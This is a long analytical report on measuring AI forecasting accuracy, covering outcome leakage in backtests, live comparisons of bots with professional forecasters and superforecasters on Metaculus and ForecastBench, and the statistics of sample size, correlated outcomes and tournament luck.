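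A frozen archive contains only what somebody chose to collect, and this can bias the test. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed Polymarket questions against 18 million Reddit posts and comments, with a strict cutoff for each question. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. But the study kept only questions for which the archive strongly supported the side that later won. A system that simply copied the prevailing view on Reddit would do well on these questions, and the results don't show how it would do on the questions left out.

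Another approach is to search the live web and filter the results to resemble the web of the past. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a language model that removes pages that are dated after the cutoff or reveal the answer. The model must be given the answer to do this, which introduces a new bias. In one case, it withheld a legitimate prediction of award nominations, made two days before the announcement, because the prediction had turned out to be right. Wang and colleagues' filter is given neither the question nor the answer and checks only whether the text was public before the forecast date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A second, more careful review of a sample of 3,087 pages found that 14 pages the filter had passed contained later information. *OracleProto* (2026) also filters pages without reference to the answer.

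Searching still helps with these controls in place. On Wang and colleagues' questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the frozen archive alone and 0.173 with both the archive and the filtered web. Across the eight models they tested, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the full improvement, so most of the benefit can't come from later pages that slipped through the filter. The weakest model gained almost nothing from the archive, moving from 0.247 to 0.245, much like gpt-oss-120b with clean pages. Weaker models may be bad at using evidence that doesn't reveal the outcome. If so, a large gain from search in a backtest of an older model is a reason to suspect that the outcomes leaked.

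### Training cutoffs

Even with a clean archive, the model may have learned the outcome in training. The usual safeguard is to ask only about events after the training cutoff. But developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the training data contain nothing later.

Paleka and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The two governments did not announce the meeting until November 8, but newspapers had discussed a possible visit during October, so the model may have guessed.

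Companies can also add facts from after a model's training cutoff to its standing instructions. Anthropic reportedly did this in its chat service, telling a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

The release date is a firmer limit, provided the company doesn't update the model or its instructions afterwards. But using it leaves less time to test in. If a model came out three months ago, only three months of events are available, and no forecast can look further ahead than that.

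### Why scores alone can't reveal leakage

To check for training leakage, developers often compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its scores on later ones. A large drop after the cutoff suggests that the model had memorised the earlier answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a model can fail this check without having memorised anything.

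They tested five leading models without search, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They then split each model's questions by date into an earlier and a later half, and measured how much the model's Brier score improved on the human crowd's in each half. GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. MiniMax-M3's gap was only 0.017, which could easily be chance.

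The likely explanation is that a model's training data is more informative about times near its cutoff. A question that resolves a month after the cutoff involves people and disputes that the data covers in detail, but after a year much of that information is out of date. Zhang and Stadie call this recency. MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only a few months, which left little time for its information to go out of date. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to questions from those months, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. If one model's real cutoff had been much later than its documented one, its gap should have stayed large.

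Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of scoring can separate the effects of recency and leakage. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. Fresher knowledge could explain the whole difference. Or the model might have scored 0.20 in both periods without leakage, which lowered the first score by 0.05. If the earlier questions were harder, its score on them without leakage could have been 0.25, with leakage lowering it by 0.10. All three explanations fit the same forecasts and outcomes.

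Scoring another thousand questions would measure the Brier score of 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The scores alone establish only that leakage lowered it by between zero and 0.85, since the Brier score without leakage can't exceed 1. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have offset the difference.

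### How partial memory improves a score

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome outright for leakage to matter. It may have read articles from after the forecast date that make one answer seem more natural. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

The extraction weight w is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it knows the answer. The distance between the forecast and the outcome shrinks by the factor 1 − w. The Brier score squares that distance, so an honest error of b falls to

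(1 − w)²b.

Take an event that happened and to which the model would honestly have given 50%, so that b = 0.25:

| Extraction weight w | Forecast | Squared error | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.2025 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.1225 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.0625 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Moving a forecast halfway to the truth removes three quarters of its squared error. Even a weight of 0.1 on the truth, which would be hard to notice in any single forecast, improves the score by almost 0.05.

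This makes it hard to conclude from a modest score that a model did not know the outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the models Wang and colleagues tested without search, had a Brier score of 0.202, and they took this as a sign that none of the models knew the outcomes. They are probably right, since their questions came after the models' stated cutoffs. But a model with an extraction weight of 0.1 and no other useful knowledge would score about the same.

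The formula also implies that leakage reduces the error most for surprising events. If the forecast without leakage for an event that happened was 10%, the error is 0.81, and a weight of 0.5 removes 0.61 of it. If that forecast was 90%, the error is only 0.01, so leakage can remove very little. A leaky backtest will therefore make a system look especially good at predicting events that others missed.

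Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that the first copy's documents stated the outcomes and the second's left them out. When the documents about a question appeared 64 times, the first copy's Brier score was better by 0.063. When they appeared once, it was better by about 0.01. The first copy did no better on questions that had no planted documents.

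The benefit was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth, broadly as the formula predicts. But the formula overstated the benefit on the hardest fifth, because the model used the leaked information less there. The formula also assumes that leaked information is never misleading.

### Measuring leakage with outside information

Scores can't separate leakage from recency without help, so the auditor needs some further fact. Zhang and Stadie propose two.

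If the model's training cutoff is known, the auditor can check whether its error jumps at that date. Error should rise only gradually as the model's information becomes outdated, so a sudden jump suggests that the model memorised outcomes from before the cutoff. For example, if the Brier score is 0.14 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.19 on those that resolved just after, leakage reduced the score by an estimated 0.05. This assumes that the model's accuracy without leakage would change smoothly across the cutoff.

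The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can understate that leakage because some events that resolve after the cutoff are practically decided before it, and because the training data may contain little about the last weeks before the cutoff.

The alternative is to compare the model with a clean one whose cutoff came before all the questions. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score goes from 0.12 on the earlier questions to 0.18 on the later ones, while the clean model's goes from 0.17 to 0.20. The clean model's score worsened by 0.03 without any leakage. The suspect model's worsened by 0.06, so the estimated effect of leakage is the remaining 0.03. Adding that to 0.12 gives a corrected score of 0.15 for the earlier questions.

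The clean model can be worse overall, but, leakage aside, its accuracy has to change by the same amount as the suspect model's. This condition is hard to meet because a clean model is usually an older one, and a weak old model may show little recency, in which case the method will count the newer model's recency as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched control, GPT-5, with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, their leakage estimate for one Qwen model rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

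The planted leaks also provided a check on the jump method. The jump was 0.052 in the model trained on the outcomes and 0.012 in its twin. The true average benefit on the questions with planted documents was 0.024, about half the larger jump. Most of the planted outcomes were No, so the model had learned to lean towards No in general. This made its forecasts worse on later questions, where Yes was more common, and made the drop at the cutoff look bigger. A jump can therefore show that leakage exists but give a poor estimate of how much to subtract.

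### What the tests found on real models

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps at the documented cutoffs of DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using models from other companies for comparison. None of the four had a statistically significant jump. In a separate test, they compared five models with GPT-5 as the clean control. Every model looked better on the earlier questions before the adjustment, but none showed significant leakage after it. Two of the adjusted estimates were significantly negative, which suggests that the control wasn't a perfect match.

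These results rule out only large effects. The tests could reliably detect leakage only if it was at least about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. Liptay and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.009 between two versions of Gemini, so undetected leakage could be several times larger than the differences developers want to measure.

Zhang and Stadie did find a difference when they used a more sensitive test, comparing GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with live forecasts from two earlier models in the same family, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. The live forecasts come from ForecastBench's archive and were made before the outcomes were known, so they can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

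Leakage is the most plausible explanation for the jump, although only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff and the researchers found jumps as large as 0.048 at dates where none should exist. In the earlier comparison, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034, but the other companies' models had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorised the same outcomes. Given the results with the planted leaks, the real benefit to GPT-5.5 may be well below 0.078.

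The jump method also worked where other evidence already pointed to leakage. After adjusting for changes in difficulty, Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a success rate about 9 percentage points higher on programming problems dated just before the model's cutoff than on those dated just after.

### What a backtest can still be used for

The most reliable backtest uses questions that opened after the model's release and would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer. It takes its evidence and search rankings from an archive saved at the time. Its scores deserve nearly as much trust as those from a live test, but few published backtests meet all these conditions. A score from any other backtest is weak evidence that a system matches human forecasters, because the humans had no chance of seeing the answers.

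Comparing two versions of one system is safer, because much of the leakage affects both equally if they use the same model, questions and archive. But a version that runs more searches on the live web will find more leaked pages, and so may appear to reason better.

Leakage can also make a harmful correction look useful. Suppose a model without leaked information would give each event in a set a 60% chance, and 60% of them happen. If its extraction weight in the backtest is 0.5, Zhang and Stadie's formula implies that it will give 80% to the events that happened and 30% to those that didn't. Every event given more than 50% happened, so the developer concludes that the model is too cautious and adds a rule that pushes forecasts above 50% close to 100%. On new events, the rule raises the model's 60% forecasts to nearly 100%, and the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to about 0.40.

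Failures in a backtest are more trustworthy than successes, because leakage usually pulls forecasts towards the truth. If a system does badly even with that help, something is probably wrong with it. Wang and colleagues found 76 questions, about a quarter of their set, on which the models on average did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, both with and without search.

Zhang and Stadie read the research records and found that some systems had relied on a launch date circulating on social media instead of a newer official statement. Others had applied a correct fact about one coin's production schedule to a different coin. A developer can find faults like these within a day, but Zhang and Stadie still recommend live tests when the developer can wait.

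## How accurate are AI forecasters on events that have not yet happened?

The two main live records of AI forecasting both begin in the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. The AI systems were initially less accurate than the human forecasters in both, but by mid-2026 the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

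### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus's testing programme, FutureEval, combines a leaderboard of language models, tournaments for bots and a comparison with people. For the comparison, Metaculus recruits ten professionals with excellent records on its site. In spring 2026 they answered 99 questions drawn at random from those given to the bots. The bots' questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15.

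Metaculus chose the ten of 173 bots with the highest total scores on the 198 questions that the professionals did not answer. If it had used the professionals' questions instead, some bots would have made the team through lucky answers, and the team would have looked better than it was. Each team's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities.

The professionals and the bots worked under slightly different conditions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots couldn't see. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so they sometimes had fresher news.

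Metaculus compares the teams using the head-to-head score, which is negative when the bots did worse. The last column of the table shows what each average would mean on a single yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the correct answer a 60% probability.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
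| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 60% |

The bots seemed to fall further behind over the first four seasons, even though language models were improving quickly, but the intervals are so wide that a constant gap of 15 points would fit all four results. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be chance. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so these figures don't show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

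In summer 2026 the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which means if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equally good, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, nearly twice the margin in spring. When the professionals gave 60%, an equivalent bot team could have given anything from 56% to 64%.

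Individual professionals were still stronger than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The bot team narrows the gap by combining its members' forecasts. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The professionals may gain less from combining their forecasts because they have already seen one another's. Adding weak bots undoes the benefit. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

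The teams' averages were close in spring even though the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, because many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other types, but there were only 27 numerical questions, so this could easily be luck.

Newer language models probably account for much of the improvement. Metaculus has run its own simple bots since 2024 with nearly unchanged instructions. One of them won the bot tournament in early 2025, but the best placed only 18th in spring 2026. More elaborate research software may have put other entrants ahead, but nine of the ten highest-placed entrants who answered a survey also used GPT-5.4, a newer model than the GPT-5.1 used by Metaculus's best bot. The rankings alone can't separate these two explanations.

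### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In the spring 2026 Cup, people had come first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen had come third. Each season's Cup has about fifty questions. Alexander's examples are who would win Nepal's election and whether the US would attack Iran.

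The Cup attracts more attention than FutureEval's team comparison but is weaker evidence. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points and a person was second with 621, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). On Metaculus' scale, that 40-point lead is about what a forecaster would gain over a rival on a single question by giving the actual outcome 60% when the rival gave it 40%. By the end of the contest, AI systems held the top two places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, likens such placings to exhibition results.

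A high rank in the Cup can also overstate how many serious competitors an AI system has beaten. In the spring Cup, most entrants answered only some of the questions, and the ranking rewards answering more of them. A Metaculus bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered over three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*.

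The winners have an advantage in how much research they can do. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's documents for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, about the Pope's travels. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. The systems also fail in ordinary ways, such as being unable to load a web page that a person could read.

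The next Cup runs until January 1, 2027, according to Metaculus (2026), so the first AI victory has not yet had a repeat test.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. The other half are market questions from Polymarket and three forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do quickly.

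In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) worked out from ForecastBench's published code how the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus that of the market price on the day the forecast was due, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose the price is 30%, a forecaster says 40%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.36 for the forecaster and 0.49 for the market, so the adjusted score is −0.13. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them.

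The leaderboard converts the average adjusted score into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the market's average squared error over all the market questions. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. In August 2026 C was 0.0769 and the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173, which gives an index of 75.6.

In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent evidence on each and combines forecasts from several language models. The institute could not reject the hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the evidence for parity is weaker for them. AI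 systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in the July results one ranked above them on market questions for the first time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions, largely alone and with little chance to revise their forecasts. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and teams consistently did better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

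The date matters because the human forecasters and the AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relies entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. The human score on market questions also comes from only 57 resolved questions. The adjustment treats market prices in 2024 and 2026 as equally hard to beat. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin now takes more skill, so the comparison understates how good the AI systems are, and if prices have become less accurate, it overstates it.

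The adjustment could unfairly favor forecasters who answered many hard questions, because forecasters in general do better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market to price. Dominus checked this by correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions, which moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The mix therefore doesn't explain why Cassi has caught up with them, though the check can't detect a change in the quality of market prices over time.

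The published index can also be misleading about change over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts changed. Later questions had been harder for the market, which raised C and lowered everyone's index. Over the same period, the leading AI score rose only from 75.8 to 76.6 on the index, but converting those figures back to adjusted scores shows an improvement from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better.

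The institute acknowledges most of the limits. It said in its announcement that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it appears not to have published any results by early December.

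Part of Good Judgment's objection does not apply to FutureEval, whose professionals make new forecasts each season and can discuss them. *Not So Fast* says Metaculus' professionals led the bots "by a large margin" in every comparison. That was true up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer 2026 results do not support it.

### When the forecaster can see the market price

Each ForecastBench market question comes with a market price recorded ten days before the forecasts are due. Most entrants see this price, as did the superforecasters in 2024. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

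AI models forecast much more accurately when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without it on identical questions. According to Dominus, their typical index is 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9, so on average these models made the forecast worse by adjusting it.

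The institute had earlier found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment complains that nobody has established whether the current leaders' forecasts follow the prices as closely. But similar numbers don't prove copying. Half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and two independent forecasters will give nearly the same probability if both think an event is almost impossible. An entrant may also have looked up a newer price, and outside entrants don't publish their instructions.

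Dominus tested whether entries beat the market, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions. Dominus repeatedly drew random samples from each entry's adjusted scores to see how much the average varied. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

That allowance is necessary because some of the hundreds of entries will look good by luck. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true advantage could be zero. If it was zero for all of them, a test that wrongly passes 2.5% of such entries would still show about two beating the market. Cassi and the superforecasters were the only two that appeared to beat it.

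Dominus argues that these two should be considered separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. On their own, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whom the institute had chosen as its human reference from the start. The institute drew attention to Cassi because it ranked high on many of the same questions, so luck on those questions could have influenced both that choice and the test result.

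The headline result also needs correcting, because Dominus describes the 442 entries as doing worse than the price they saw, but the adjusted scores compare them with the price on the due date, ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the earlier one, so an entrant who copied the price they saw would appear to be 0.008 worse than the market. The 442 probably include some entries that did as well as the price they saw, and the count of zero winners may leave out some that did better.

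A simpler comparison avoids this fault but doesn't account for luck. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a program that submitted the earlier price. The superforecasters scored 4.7 index points above that program, and Cassi scored 5.7 points above it. Most systems therefore didn't improve on the price, though the best ones probably did. The size of their improvement is uncertain, since Cassi's adjusted score of −0.022 has a confidence interval from −0.040 to −0.006.

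### Matching superforecasters and beating the market

Cassi can match the superforecasters without clearly beating the market because the superforecasters' own lead over the market is small and uncertain. Matching them means making errors about as large as theirs on comparable questions, while beating the market requires information, or a way of using it, that the price doesn't already reflect.

Whether an AI forecaster must beat prediction markets to be useful depends on what forecasts the user already has. A trader who can see a price on Polymarket benefits only if the AI's forecast improves on that price. A company that wants to know whether one of its suppliers will fail probably has no market to consult and would otherwise have to hire people to make the forecast. A system as good as superforecasters would be valuable to that company even if it never beat a market.

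The evidence that people forecast better than markets is weak. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Good Judgment chose the comparison and did the scoring.

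About two fifths of the superforecasters' advantage came from Iowa, where they gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. They were also more confident than Polymarket in the Democrats who won Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. One correct view about how well the party would do nationally could have improved all four forecasts.

*Not So Fast* also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market but didn't beat it, and in its explanation for April 2026 it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says that the superforecasters did better. A week before the September 2025 cut, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The gain was small, because moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens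 improves the Brier score by only 0.006. The test was also a backtest, though with controls against leakage, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year.

Prophet Arena, another live benchmark, takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi and measures both the accuracy of a system's forecasts and the return from betting on them. Betting returns show more directly than a comparison with people whether a trader could profit from the forecasts, but a few large wins can account for most of the return.

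AI forecasters that match the best people may also share their errors, which a comparison between the two would not reveal. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), both have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by the end of November.

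### What kinds of questions these records cover

Decision-makers often need to know what will happen if they act, but the main live records contain few questions of that kind. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found, about a year before he wrote, that AI systems were significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. They expected better measurements within a few months.

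Good Judgment also doubts that ForecastBench's market questions differ from its dataset questions as much as their names suggest. Two of the institute's examples ask whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports or climate records can settle these questions, and a system with good base rates may do well on them without much insight into politics or war.

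Nearly all the evidence comes from short-term forecasts. Most questions in the FutureX benchmark are about events due within about a week, and all of FutureEval's spring 2026 questions were about events less than five months away.

ForecastBench includes questions about much later dates, but only resolved questions count towards these comparisons. The Cassi entry that overtook the superforecasters on market questions is dated May 10, 2026, so its oldest forecasts were three months old when Dominus analysed the results on August 11. Market questions with later deadlines could have counted by then only if they had resolved early. A full year's results for that version of Cassi can't exist before May 2027.

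## How can a faulty forecaster be told from an unlucky one?

If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, that doesn't prove the forecaster faulty, because even a perfect forecaster's 10% events happen about one time in ten. It is at most weak evidence of a fault. The event would have been three times as likely if its true chance were 30%, so it justifies slightly more suspicion.

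A few misses aren't much more informative than one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 90% chance. Even if those probabilities are right, there is a 7% chance of three or more misses. With 100 such events, the same miss rate is decisive evidence of a faulty forecaster, since the chance of 30 or more misses would be about one in 40 million if the probabilities were right.

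A test also has to catch faulty forecasters. Suppose events forecast at 90% have a true chance of only 80%. A developer who investigates after three misses in ten will catch this fault 32% of the time. With 100 events, a threshold of 15 misses keeps the risk of a false alarm at 7% and catches the fault 92% of the time.

### How many questions a comparison needs

To compare two forecasters on the same questions, a developer needs to know how much the difference between their scores varies from one question to the next. If d is the true average gap and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the number of independent questions needed is about

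n = 7.85 × s²/d².

This gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)². A measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, the measured gap will pass it four times out of five.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points in the spring 2026 FutureEval comparison, with a 95% confidence interval extending 3.6 points either side. Over 99 questions, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would therefore take about 1,650 questions. At three seasons a year and 99 questions a season, Metaculus would need more than five years to ask that many, and nobody would still be using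 the 2026 bots by then.

*Foresight Arena* calculates that detecting an improvement of 0.02 on the market's Brier score takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and that detecting half that improvement, 0.01, takes about four times as many.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a rule for estimating, from the forecasts alone, how much two forecasters' scores could differ by luck. If their forecasts typically differ by δ on n questions, the standard error of the difference between their average Brier scores is at most δ/√n. For forecasts that differ by about 10 percentage points on 100 questions, this is 0.01, so a difference in scores below about 0.02 could easily be luck. MacKay won a tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

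Under this rule, a developer may still need many questions to test a small correction. Two similar versions share most of their luck, which makes them easier to compare, but a small correction can also improve the score only slightly. If it moves every forecast by δ, exactly onto the true probability, the Brier score improves by δ² on average. For that improvement to equal two standard errors, the developer needs up to 4/δ² questions, which is 400 for a correction of 10 percentage points and 1,600 for one of five.

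Research on AI forecasting often uses fewer questions than this. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 Metaculus questions to test whether deliberation between language models improves their forecasts. When different models had the same information, deliberation improved the log score by 0.020, which was statistically significant (p = 0.017). When each had different information, the improvement was 0.022 but not significant (p = 0.182), because the changes varied twice as much from question to question. These results don't show that deliberation works only when the models have the same information.

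A result of "no effect" can be just as uninformative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether the biases of language models spread to human forecasters, used 179 questions and had only 23% power to detect an effect of the size it observed. The paper says about 500 questions would give 80% power, but its own standard error implies that about 1,300 are needed.

### Outcomes that share a cause

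All these figures assume that the questions are independent. A surprise ceasefire might settle questions about oil prices, shipping, sanctions and an election, and a forecaster who didn't expect it would miss on all of them. If the results on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 questions are worth about nine. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in this case.

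This weakens the case against the forecaster with 30 misses in 100. If the events are independent, 30 misses is nearly seven standard deviations above the expected ten. If the correlation between events is 0.1, it is only two standard deviations above, which is suspicious but not decisive.

Correlation is less of a problem when it is confined to small groups of forecasts. Suppose a benchmark covers 50 unrelated statistics at eight horizons each, and the results for the same statistic have a correlation of 0.5. The 400 forecasts provide about as much information as 89 independent ones, and doubling the number of statistics doubles that figure. An analyst can allow for the correlation by treating each statistic, with all its horizons, as a single case when calculating the margin of error.

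Running a model repeatedly on the same question adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that judged ten times whether an answer was correct. The ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

The results of comparisons between systems can share a cause too. Metaculus ran eight language models in spring 2026 at both standard and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting scored better in all eight pairs. If each comparison were a coin flip, this would happen one time in 256. But Wilson points out that all the bots answered the same questions, so the pairs aren't fully independent. A few questions that happened to suit longer reasoning could have put the higher setting ahead in several pairs.

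### Why the leader is often lucky

The more forecasters enter a contest, the luckier the winner is likely to have been. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. When only two forecasters competed, the more accurate one usually won. For example, a forecaster with errors of 10 points beat one with errors of 20 points 92% of the time. But with all 300 entrants, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate ones never won.

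An inaccurate forecaster can win a large tournament because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random has a much worse expected score of 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.018. But among hundreds of such entrants, a few will happen to lean the right way on most questions. Aldous estimates that the winning score would be about 0.23.

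The effect was weaker when even the best entrants made errors of 15 points. The simulated entrants also made independent errors, whereas bots that use the same language model and read the same news will make many of the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chances for one of them to win by luck. Even so, Wilson found that none of the ten highest-ranked bots in spring 2026 was clearly better than the others. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and a typical confidence interval was 8.5 points wide.

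Reports of trading profits are harder to judge because nobody knows how many people tried. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believed him. With fair bets, the chance of doing this is at most 35 in 2 million, or about one in 57,000. If the account is accurate, luck alone is an unlikely explanation unless tens of thousands of traders tried something similar, and founders whose systems lost money have little reason to mention it. A modest advantage combined with a lot of luck could also produce such a result.

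### Gambling for rank

A forecaster can also improve its chance of coming first by making worse forecasts, as in the hidden-coin example. Paleka and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that, in September 2024, forecasts political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. If the system assumes that one presidential candidate will win, its forecasts are worse on average, but it can come first if that candidate does win.

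Some people gamble in forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. A developer can also accidentally select for gambling by testing 20 versions of a system and keeping one that happened to lean towards the winning candidate.

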